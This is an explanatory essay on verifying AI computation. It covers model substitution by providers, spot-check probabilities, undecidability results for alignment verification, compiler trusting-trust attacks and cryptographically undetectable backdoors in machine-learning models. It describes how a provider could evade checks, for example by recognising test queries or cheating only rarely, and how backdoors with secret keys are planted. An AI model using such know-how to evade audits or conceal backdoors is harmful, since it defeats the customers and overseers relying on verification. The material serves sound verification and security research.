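# Verifying that an AI operator runs the computation it claims, and the limits of such checks

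## What exactly does an AI operator claim, and what can an outsider see?

Verification of AI computation means trying to establish, from outside, whether the party running an AI system ran the model it named in the way it described. That party is called the prover, or the provider when it sells access to a model. The verifier, who checks the claim, may be a customer, an auditor, a regulator or another state. Few people who rely on a large language model run it themselves. They send text to a company's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive text back, along with a bill based on the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, describe the customer as handing over data and receiving claims about which model ran and how many tokens it consumed. Of the 120 security studies they reviewed,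 only 13.3% dealt mainly with whether the service is the one the customer pays for, whether it stays available and affordable, or who is accountable for it.

A service can behave differently from the model it claims to run, as happened with Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot published the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, so many vendors run their own copies and sell access to them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these vendors reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference implementation in their tool calls, the structured requests a model makes for other software to run a search or a calculation. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and to Moonshot's own service, and records which replies end in a tool call. It then takes the harmonic mean of two shares: the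 share of the vendor's tool calls that the official service also made, and the share of the official service's tool calls that the vendor also made.

A score of 72% is less bad than it sounds, because Moonshot's own service doesn't score 100% either. When Moonshot ran the test on it repeatedly in November 2025, the average was 76% for one version of the model and 84% for another, because the model picks its words partly at random. Moonshot therefore set the minimum acceptable scores at 73% and 80%. Two vendors of each version scored below the minimum, the lowest at 50.6%. Those vendors may still have been running the right weights. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to misused decoding settings, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* links tool-call problems on vLLM, a popular program for serving models, to the templates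 that turn a conversation into model input.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that arose in August 2025 within the company's own service for its Claude models. From August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. A misconfiguration put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler fault sometimes excluded the most probable next token. Users complained from early August, but the last rollback on Anthropic's own API came on September 12. The company's evaluations had missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that went wrong.

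A customer can get something other than what they paid for without anyone having cheated, but providers also have reasons to cheat. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the term "model substitution" for advertising one model and serving another. The obvious motive is to save money, because a model with 70 billion weights is far cheaper to run than one with 405 billion.

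### Four kinds of claim

"We run model M for you" can mean at least four things. Suppose a hospital buys access to M to summarise patients' notes.

- **Weights claim:** the provider's server holds the weights of M.
- **Output claim:** this summary came from these notes, through M, under the agreed specification. The specification is the full description of the computation: weights, numerical precision, sampling settings, software, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts ahead of the user's text).
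- **Behaviour claim:** the system never reveals one patient's details to another, whatever anyone types.
- **No-other-computation claim:** the provider's machines did the declared work and nothing else. They did not, for instance, also train a new model on the notes.

Evidence for the weights claim does little to support the output claim. A server can hold M in memory and answer from something else, and even an honest server can run M's weights incorrectly, as happened with Anthropic's compiler fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, gives a clearer example. It traces a month of complaints about the company's coding product to three changes outside the layer that runs the model, so a check of the weights alone would have passed throughout. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's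 earlier reasoning, and added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short. In tests of individual prompt lines, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

A million verified outputs would not establish a behaviour claim either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) infer in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators cannot test every input and must guess which ones are relevant. Evaluators' guesses have missed backdoors, which are bad behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

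The no-other-computation claim is about the operator's machines. Knowing everything about the model M, including how it behaves on every input, would not tell an outsider what the next rack is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole framework on this distinction between declared and undeclared computing. Checking declared computing involves confirming that the reports are accurate and that the reported models have the required properties. To check for undeclared computing, a verifier must account for all the work in known data centres and then rule out the existence of undisclosed ones.

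Formal definitions tend to cover only part of what an operator claims. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity as requiring that, for every request in a given workload, the distribution of answers from the actual service lies within a small distance ε of the distribution from the contracted model, and the charge matches the published price for the usage. This is a good definition of what a customer buys, but it is weaker than the output claim, since a different computation with nearly the same distribution of answers would satisfy it. It also does not cover the provider's other machines.

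### How a model produces a token

A language model generates text one token at a time. The software encodes the text so far as numbers and uses the model's weights to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then chooses one token using a sampling rule, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Karvonen and colleagues describe the sampling rule that most current serving software uses. The seed, a starting number for a random-number generator, fixes a noise value g_i for each token i. With logits ℓ_i and temperature T, the software chooses the token with the largest value of

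ℓ_i + T · g_i

At temperature zero there is no noise, so the top-scoring token is always chosen. Higher temperatures make the other tokens more likely to be chosen. Many services also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. The logits, the settings and the seed together determine which token is chosen.

For example, a model might be choosing between two tokens, "Paris" with a logit of 5.0 and "Lyon" with 3.0, to which the seed gives noise of 0.1 and 2.0. At temperature 1 the totals are 5.1 and 5.0, so the model writes "Paris". At temperature 1.1 the noise is multiplied by 1.1, which makes the totals 5.11 and 5.2, so it writes "Lyon". It also writes "Lyon" at temperature 1 if slightly different weights produce logits of 4.9 and 3.1, because the totals are then 5.0 and 5.1. Someone who sees only the word "Lyon" cannot tell whether the provider changed the temperature, the weights or the seed.

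Quantization changes a model's weights slightly by storing each number with fewer bits. 70 billion weights take 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller copy needs less hardware and often runs faster, and most of its answers look the same. Cai and colleagues count undisclosed quantization as a form of model substitution, which seems right, at least where the specification names a precision.

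### Hashes, commitments and what it means to pass a check

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same result. Changing one bit of one weight gives an unrelated hash, so comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical but not whether they are close. Judged by its hash, a lightly quantized copy of M looks as different from M as another company's model does.

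A provider that publishes a hash of its weights has committed to them. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, but it prevents the provider from later swapping in a different file and claiming it was the original. *NanoZK* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement. It ties each proof to such a commitment, so an auditor can check outputs against the committed weights without seeing them. A commitment alone identifies the file the provider claims to run but doesn't prove that this file produced the outputs.

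If a provider produces evidence only on request, after the service, that evidence may describe a computation run for the verifier and not the one the customer received. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reserves the word "binding" for schemes in which the provider commits before the verifier's query.

A check can err by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one. Soundness limits the first error, so that a false claim passes with at most a stated small probability. The guarantee always applies to a particular class of cheating strategies. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) separates full soundness, which covers any strategy, from "other-model soundness", which covers only a provider that runs a different model and then commits honestly to the record of that run. The weaker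 version is useful against a provider that reroutes traffic to a lighter model at busy hours, but it should not be relied on against one that would also falsify the record.

The opposite error is a false alarm, in which an honest provider fails the check. Computers round their arithmetic, and different chips round in different orders, so an honest rerun rarely gives exactly the same logits. Karvonen and colleagues first run the specification on trusted hardware to measure how much honest runs differ, then flag a provider only when its divergence score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the check catches more substitutions but also flags more honest providers.

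It also matters which statement the check is sound for. Several methods compare fingerprints of a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the logits. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a match shows only that the model would produce those activations if given this text, not that it wrote the text.

### What the verifier can see

Casper and colleagues gave the levels of access their usual names: black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box. These levels suit an auditor studying a model, but a verifier checking what a data centre did needs further kinds of evidence, which Baker and colleagues list.

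| Access | What the verifier gets | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Text replies to chosen queries | The model behind the replies, and every input not tried |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as token probabilities or activations | The rest of the computation |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients (which show how changes in the numbers would alter the output), and the right to retrain the model | Whether customers are served from this copy |
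| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results | Whatever the operator withheld or never wrote down |
| Hardware records | Logs and attestations, which are statements signed by the chip about the software loaded on it | Chips that produce no such records |
| Physical and human | Network taps, power meters, site visits, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Sites nobody knows about |

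Most verifiers have only the kinds of access listed near the top of this table. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, Google's Vertex AI for five, and Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock for none. Outside evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities get more access, but not always much more. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

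Customers also cannot reach the lower rows of the table just by paying. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences and found that a customer acting alone could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect against the provider, so the provider has to cooperate.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance that depend on the auditor's access. At the first level, an auditor spends some weeks on one system, largely trusts the company's statements, and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the second, the auditor works for months and confirms that the deployed model is the one being examined, but could still miss an undisclosed "shadow" system. The third adds years of continuous monitoring and an account of how the computing power was used. The fourth should remain reliable even when a well-resourced party exploits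 every opportunity to cheat, as arms-control treaties require. Brundage and colleagues consider the third level very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Checking every computation in full would require roughly a second data centre, so verifiers usually rely on spot checks. The prover commits to a record of all its computations, then the verifier picks some at random and checks only those in full.

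Suppose a share q of the computations is false and each check is perfect. One random check misses with probability 1 − q, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of catching at least one false computation is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 1% and n = 300, this comes to about 95%. The formula does not include the total number of computations, so for the same q, a larger workload needs no more samples. Cloud storage has relied on the same fact for years. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that if a server has corrupted 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks, checking about 460 random blocks detects the corruption with more than 99% probability.

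Rare faults take many more checks to catch. At q = 0.1%, the same 300 checks succeed only 26% of the time, and a 95% chance of success takes about 3,000. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so 300 perfect checks would have had a 91% chance of catching it. On Google's cloud, where it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, the chance would have been about one in a thousand.

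The formula leans on several assumptions, and each can fail.

The sample must be unpredictable, and the provider must commit to everything before learning what the verifier will pick. If the provider can recognise test queries, it can serve those correctly and use less computation on the rest. The formula then describes only the queries the provider expected someone to check.

The 95% figure also assumes that the checks are perfect. If each one detects a false computation only half the time, the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks at q = 1% falls to 78%. False alarms are a bigger problem because they accumulate by the same formula. If a check wrongly fails 1% of honest computations, 300 checks have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm against an honest provider. Practical schemes therefore judge the total evidence from many tokens and do not treat a single mismatch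 as proof of fraud.

Last, the record must be complete. The verifier samples only from what the prover declared, so no number of spot checks can reveal computation left off the record. Spot checks can support output claims in bulk, but not the claim that no other computation took place.

### Why a modest chance of being caught may be enough

Whether 95% is enough depends on who is cheating, though a cryptographer might find it unimpressive because cryptographic guarantees usually fail with a probability too small to matter. Cryptography long worked mainly with semi-honest adversaries, who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, and malicious ones, who may do anything. In 2007 Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed one in between. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, because exposure would bring embarrassment,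 lost reputation and bad press. They thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy.

Their guarantee is that any attempt to cheat will be detected with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it, which gives ε = 1/2. Preparing ten copies raises ε to 9/10. A party can still cheat, escape detection and get what it wanted.

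If a provider faces a 95% chance of exposure, cheating is profitable on average only if the gain is more than 19 times the loss from being caught. The provider could lower its risk by cheating less often, but to keep the chance of detection under 5% against 300 perfect checks, it would have to limit itself to about 170 false answers per million. Running a cheaper model on so few requests saves a trivial amount of money. Sampling is effective against model substitution because the provider's profit and its risk of detection both grow with the number of substitutions.

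Random sampling offers little protection when an operator can gain enough from a single false computation. If one of a million committed records is false, a random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. Ateniese and colleagues found the same difference in storage, where spot checks work well against a server that deletes data to resell the space but badly against one that hides the loss of a few bytes. A provider that cheats to increase its profits resembles the first server. A state that needs to hide one forbidden training run is much closer to the second, and it may not fear embarrassment enough to count as a covert adversary.

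## What do the undecidability theorems rule out, and what do they leave possible?

Spot checks sample the runs that a provider has recorded, but a behaviour claim also covers inputs that nobody has tried. For example, the hospital's provider promises that its system never reveals one patient's details to another, whatever anyone types. To check that promise, a verifier would have to analyse the program itself. Two theorems about computation limit what such an analysis can achieve, but they rule out much less than some writers on AI safety claim when citing them as proof that nobody can verify an advanced AI system.

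### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Running the program gives the answer only if it finishes, because a program that is still running after a year could still finish later.

No algorithm solves the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program halts on a given input. The proof derives from Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a checker H always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p, uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no such checker exists.

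A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm gets every case right. The undecidability theorems are about idealised computers with no limit on memory or time.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A program computes a partial function: for each input it either returns an output or runs forever, in which case the function has no value there. A property is semantic if it depends only on this function, so two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

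**Theorem.** For any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the program has the property.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved this for properties of the set of values a program produces. The version above is the usual modern one.

The proof turns a supposed safety checker into a halting checker. Suppose SAFE is an algorithm that takes any program and decides whether it avoids a certain forbidden text on every input. Let "leak" be some program that does output the forbidden text. To find out whether a program a halts on an input i, write a new program t that works as follows:

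1. Whatever input y it receives, t ignores y at first and runs a on i, without showing the result.
2. If that run ends, t runs "leak" on y and returns whatever "leak" returns.

If a runs forever on i, then t never reaches step 2 and outputs nothing on any input. It therefore never outputs the forbidden text, so SAFE must pass it. If a halts on i, then t computes the same function as "leak", so SAFE must fail it. We can therefore tell from SAFE's verdict on t whether a halts on i. Writing the text of t is mechanical and doesn't require running it, so SAFE would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

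The nowhere-defined function is computed by a program that runs forever on every input. The proof requires that exactly one of this function and the program used in step 2 have the property. Here a silent program counts as safe, so step 2 needed an unsafe program. If the property were "answers every question", the nowhere-defined function would lack it, and step 2 would need a program that has it. A suitable program always exists because the property is non-trivial. Textbooks often assume that the nowhere-defined function lacks the property and leave the other case to the reader, but safety promises of the form "never does X" fall under that other case.

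### What the theorem leaves open

Rice added a qualification right after the theorem: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The theorem rules out any single algorithm that is right about every program. A verifier who relaxes any part of that requirement can often get an answer.

One option the theorems leave open is to prove something about a particular program. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented a computer-checked proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4 do what their specification requires. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs on a machine may do. The proof covers every input but assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly. Rice's theorem did not rule out this proof, because people supplied an argument for this one program and the computer only had to check it.

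A verifier can also let the checker abstain. Type checkers in many programming languages effectively do this, since they reject any program they cannot approve, including some harmless ones. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) identifies a limit of checkers that can abstain. It calls a checker accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. Its central example is a program G that runs the checker on G itself, loops forever if the checker answers that G always halts, and otherwise stops. An accurate checker can never answer that G always halts, because G would then loop. So G does halt, and anyone who trusts the checker can show this in a few lines, but the checker itself cannot give that answer. This limit seems minor for a verifier, because G was constructed only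 to expose it and a hospital has no reason to want G certified.

Two further kinds of check avoid the theorem because they don't concern a program's behaviour on all inputs. One compares hashes, which depend only on the text of a file. The other checks a single finished run. Such a run took a finite number of steps, so a verifier who has the program, the input and the random seed can repeat them or, in some schemes, check a mathematical proof that they took place.

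Rice's theorem thus applies to only one of the provider's four claims, the behaviour claim. The other three aren't semantic. The weights claim is about a file, and the output claim is about a run that has ended. The no-other-computation claim is hard to check, but for reasons unrelated to undecidability.

Researchers have sometimes drawn broader conclusions from Rice's theorem. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent AI will stay contained. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, built a separate formalism for the traits of machines and found that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. Deciding whether a machine is contained or moral may therefore be possible under some definitions of those words.

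*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will be unpredictable. A narrower claim is true. A single fixed program can have an undecidable halting problem if its inputs include other programs for it to run, which means no algorithm can predict, for every input, whether it will finish. An AI agent that executes whatever code a user sends it would be such a program if it had unlimited memory. Someone could still prove particular things about the agent, such as that a filter on its output always removes a certain word.

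### Finite machines and very large numbers

Real computers have limited memory, which makes their properties decidable. A machine with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps without outside input, it must have repeated a state, and it will cycle through the same states forever. One can therefore decide whether it halts by running it until it either stops or passes 2^m steps.

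The undecidability theorems also don't rule out checking a language model that accepts prompts up to a fixed length, because a verifier could in principle try every prompt. But there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens and 10^5000 of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. The remaining obstacle is computing time, so the useful question is whether some method is much faster than trying every prompt.

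In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that a basic verification problem is NP-complete even for simple neural networks. The networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and the problem is to decide whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range. If such an input exists, anyone can check it quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists. Katz and colleagues still verified properties of networks with 300 ReLU units, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with size, so a particular network may be much easier to verify.

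Research on verifying transformers, the networks behind today's language models, is sparse, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). Most of the theory concerns whether a given transformer accepts any input at all. For example, if "accept" means "detect that a reply reveals a patient's details", then proving the system safe means proving that no input leads to acceptance.

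*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a transformer encoder, which reads a text and returns a verdict on it, accepts any input at all. The problem is undecidable for idealised encoders that take inputs of any length and calculate with unlimited precision, and it remains undecidable if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Limiting inputs to n tokens makes it decidable for every kind of encoder whose parts an algorithm can compute, though it is still NP-complete when effort is measured against n. Fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has a set number of bits as on a real chip, also makes the problem decidable, even without a limit on length, but the hardest cases provably take at least exponential time.

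*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses a different idealisation, in which each position attends to exactly one other position. It proves that the acceptance problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the worst cases need memory exponential in the transformer's size. Part of the reason is that a small transformer can implement an enormous counter, and the shortest input it accepts can have a length doubly exponential in its size. Even 2^(2^10) has 309 digits. The result matters less in practice because every deployed model has a length limit that excludes such inputs.

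Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that deciding whether two transformers accept exactly the same inputs is also EXPSPACE-complete. So when two weight files have different hashes, no practical method can tell in every case whether the difference ever affects an answer.

The results for limited inputs are closer to a verifier's situation. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), deciding whether a transformer never gives a certain output is co-NP-complete, even when input length is limited and the transformer has only two attention layers with one head each. For a problem in co-NP, a "no" answer always has a short proof. Here, the proof that a model leaks is a single prompt that produces the output, which anyone can confirm by running the model once. Most complexity theorists doubt that every safe model has a comparably short proof of safety.

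These are all worst-case results, so they don't show that a particular trained model is hard to analyse. That is less reassuring when the prover built the model and might have wanted it to be hard to analyse. Cryptographers, for example, have designed backdoors so that no efficient inspection can find them.

### Does it help to build machines that always halt?

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but propose a way round it. They imagine a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and computes whether the output is acceptable. An AI system is aligned, in their sense, if the judge would approve its output for every input.

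1. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned.
2. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts.
3. If its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, there are 2^L of them. Running the judge on every one decides the matter.
4. Putting the network in a loop, as an AI agent does, can destroy this guarantee, but a counter that forces the loop to end restores it.
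5. Developers should therefore build systems that always halt, out of parts with proven properties, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards.

Steps 1 and 2 are sound, but the rest of the argument attributes to halting what actually follows from limiting the inputs. Melo and colleagues write that guaranteeing a decision about halting also makes other non-trivial properties decidable. By itself, that claim is false. Rice had already extended the theorem to programs that halt on every input, and even to programs whose loops all have a limit set before they start. For example, suppose a program receives a number n, runs some other program for n steps, and outputs 1 if that other program has finished by then and 0 otherwise. The first program halts on every input, but whether it ever outputs 1 depends on whether the other program ever halts, so no general algorithm can decide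 it.

The argument works if the inputs have a maximum length, as in step 3. It also works if the counter in step 4 sets the same limit on the number of steps for every input, because the program can then read only a limited amount. Commercial language models meet both conditions, so the decidability conclusion holds for them.

Exhaustive checking is of limited use to a verifier, as Melo and colleagues recognise. They call it "decidable, though intractable" and suggest that designers aim for about 2^80 cases rather than 2^1,000,000. A computer that made a billion billion checks per second would finish 2^80 cases in two weeks. But 80 bits hold fewer than five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so the check would cover only prompts about as long as a sentence fragment.

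Melo and colleagues also offer a cheaper design, which seems to me the most useful part of the paper.

The system runs the judge on each output before anyone sees it, and replaces a rejected output with a harmless one that the judge approves. This makes the system aligned by construction, without anyone having to search through the inputs. The guarantee depends on how accurate the judge is. A simple program can look for patients' names in a summary, but it could easily miss a description that identifies someone without naming them. The hospital would also need evidence that the provider ran the filter, which turns the behaviour claim back into an output claim.

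### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita replied to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026), accepting their premises but arguing that finite, halting machines don't escape the problem, because it returns when a verifier wants a guarantee for all finite machines at once.

It relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations among them, such as a set of computers and the cables between them. A first-order sentence describes such structures using "for every", "there is", "and", "or" and "not", as in "every computer has a cable to some other computer". Trakhtenbrot proved that if the language has at least one relation between pairs of objects, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary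 first-order sentence is true in every finite structure. No algorithm can even list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

This proof also relies on the halting problem. For any program, one can write a sentence describing a complete record of a run, with a grid of moments and memory cells, the starting state, the rules for moving from each moment to the next, and a final moment at which the program stops. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if the program halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the program runs forever.

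Trakhtenbrot's theorem is limited in the same way as Rice's. It rules out a single algorithm that decides whether any given sentence is true in all finite structures, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving this of a particular sentence, just as a programmer can prove that one sorting program works on lists of every length. A hospital's verifier has the even narrower task of checking one property of one system on one hardware configuration. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search decides such a case, but adds that it may be infeasible, like searching the roughly 10^44 positions of chess. The two papers therefore agree about a fixed deployed system. Trakhtenbrot's theorem would matter to a regulator who wanted one automatic tool to certify any specification on any possible machine, but checking a given provider doesn't require such a tool.

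Gumbau Mezquita demands the wider guarantee because an AI system might rewrite itself, and its next version could be any finite machine. The paper represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to that property.

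One of the theorem's conditions is that the nowhere-defined function lacks the safety property. As stated, the theorem therefore doesn't cover promises such as "never reveals a patient's details", which a program keeps if it never outputs anything. This gap is easy to close, because Rice's theorem requires only that one computable function has the property and another lacks it.

A more restrictive condition is that if two programs compute the same function, their successors must also compute the same function as each other. Further training doesn't generally meet this condition, because two networks can give identical answers with different weights and then learn different things from the same data. The proof therefore doesn't directly cover a model that changes by training.

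The paper also draws a stronger conclusion that doesn't follow, that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. It infers from this that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have lasting certificates. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it halts on every input, and the change keeps the program's output on input 0 but makes it run forever on all other inputs. No program is safe after that change, so a checker that always answers "unsafe" is right about every program that was safe before it.

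For other changes, no general checker can always tell whether the program will still have the required property. Suppose the program must return 0 on input 0, and the change makes it respond to input 0 as it previously responded to input 1. Knowing that the program complies now doesn't help predict whether it will comply after the change. How much a verifier can know in advance depends on which changes the system is allowed to make, and a designer can restrict those.

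A verifier can also require a fresh check before a provider puts an updated model into use, because the weights of a language model normally stay fixed while it serves customers, and an update arrives as a new file with a new hash. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement and notes that it causes delays and lost availability. These are a real problem for an agent that rewrites its own code every few minutes, but much less so for a service that changes models every few months. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that it is an empirical question whether a particular system ever goes wrong in a way that a checker misses.

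The paper's last argument is that if a verifier sees a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, some system will behave well on exactly those inputs and badly elsewhere. This is true, and a serious problem for anyone who judges a model by its replies. But the paper wrongly extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time. A proof like seL4's is a finite text that covers infinitely many inputs, because it is derived from the code rather than from a sample of outputs. To attempt a similar proof for the hospital, a verifier would need M's weights, the software around them, and a definition of "reveals a patient's details" precise enough for a computer to apply.

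## Does inspecting the code or the weights settle the matter?

Few auditors get the source code of a provider's serving software, the model's weights, and as much time as they want to study both. Even if the hospital's provider granted all of this, the program on its servers could differ from the source code the auditor read, and the weights of M could contain behaviour that no practical inspection would find.

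### From source code to running program

People write software as source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the instructions that a chip executes. Anyone who reads only the source relies on the compiler to translate it faithfully. Ken Thompson explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his Turing Award lecture printed in 1984, that a tampered compiler can add malicious code to the programs it translates. These include new versions of the compiler itself, so the tampering survives even when the compiler's own source code is clean. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they didn't write entirely themselves, however carefully they read the source. The same attack could sit in lower layers, down to the chip's microcode, where it would be harder to find.

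Wheeler, in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (ACSAC 2005), credits Karger and Schell with publishing the attack in 1974. He adds that Thompson tried it and gained complete control of another system, whose owners never noticed. Compilers also introduce faults by accident, as Anthropic's did in 2025, and someone who reads only the serving code could easily miss them.

One reply is to make builds reproducible, so that anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a compiler that writes the time into its output. Once developers have removed these differences, several parties can build the program independently and compare hashes. If a vendor added something during its own build, its hash would differ from the others. But if everyone uses the same tampered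 compiler, they all get the same tampered program and the hashes still match.

Wheeler addresses that problem by checking one compiler with another. Suppose the auditor has a compiler A and what is supposed to be its source code.

1. The auditor compiles A's source code with an unrelated compiler B. The result, A′, contains different instructions from A because B translated it, but it should behave in the same way.
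2. The auditor uses A′ to compile A's source code again.
3. If A is an honest product of its source code, the new program should match A bit for bit.

B may have faults, as long as it doesn't share A's tampering. The comparison in step 3 also works only if the builds are reproducible. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* (Wheeler, 2009) formally proves that the method works and demonstrates it on three compilers, including the widely used GCC.

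A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, which someone must still read. When Wheeler announced the result, Gadi Evron (2009) pointed out in a mailing-list reply that the problem continues above and below the compiler until people take something on faith. Wheeler answered that one can count other components as part of "the compiler" and check them too. That is reasonable, but an AI service has many such components, including drivers, graphics-chip compilers and firmware from several companies. Even with a verified build, the hospital still doesn't know which program the server loaded.

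Model weights have no human-written source code, because training computes them from data. Even if every compiler in the chain can be trusted, the result is billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has secretly kept a key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

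Their definition of a backdoor has two parts: a training procedure that produces a model together with a secret key, and a procedure that uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one that honest training would have produced. Write h for the honest model, h̃ for the backdoored one and A for the test, which outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. For every test A that runs in polynomial time, the definition requires

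|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(n) is a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. The weaker of the definition's two main versions, **black-box undetectability**, lets the test only send inputs to the model and see the answers. The stronger version, **white-box undetectability**, gives the test the complete description of the model, including every weight.

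Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in three settings, each time assuming that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain problem.

| Undetectable to | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests | Any model | One-way functions exist: they are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| White-box tests | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units and a random, untrained first layer | Finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices is hard, even for quantum computers |
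| White-box tests | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a random, untrained first layer | Finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network is hard (the planted clique conjecture) |

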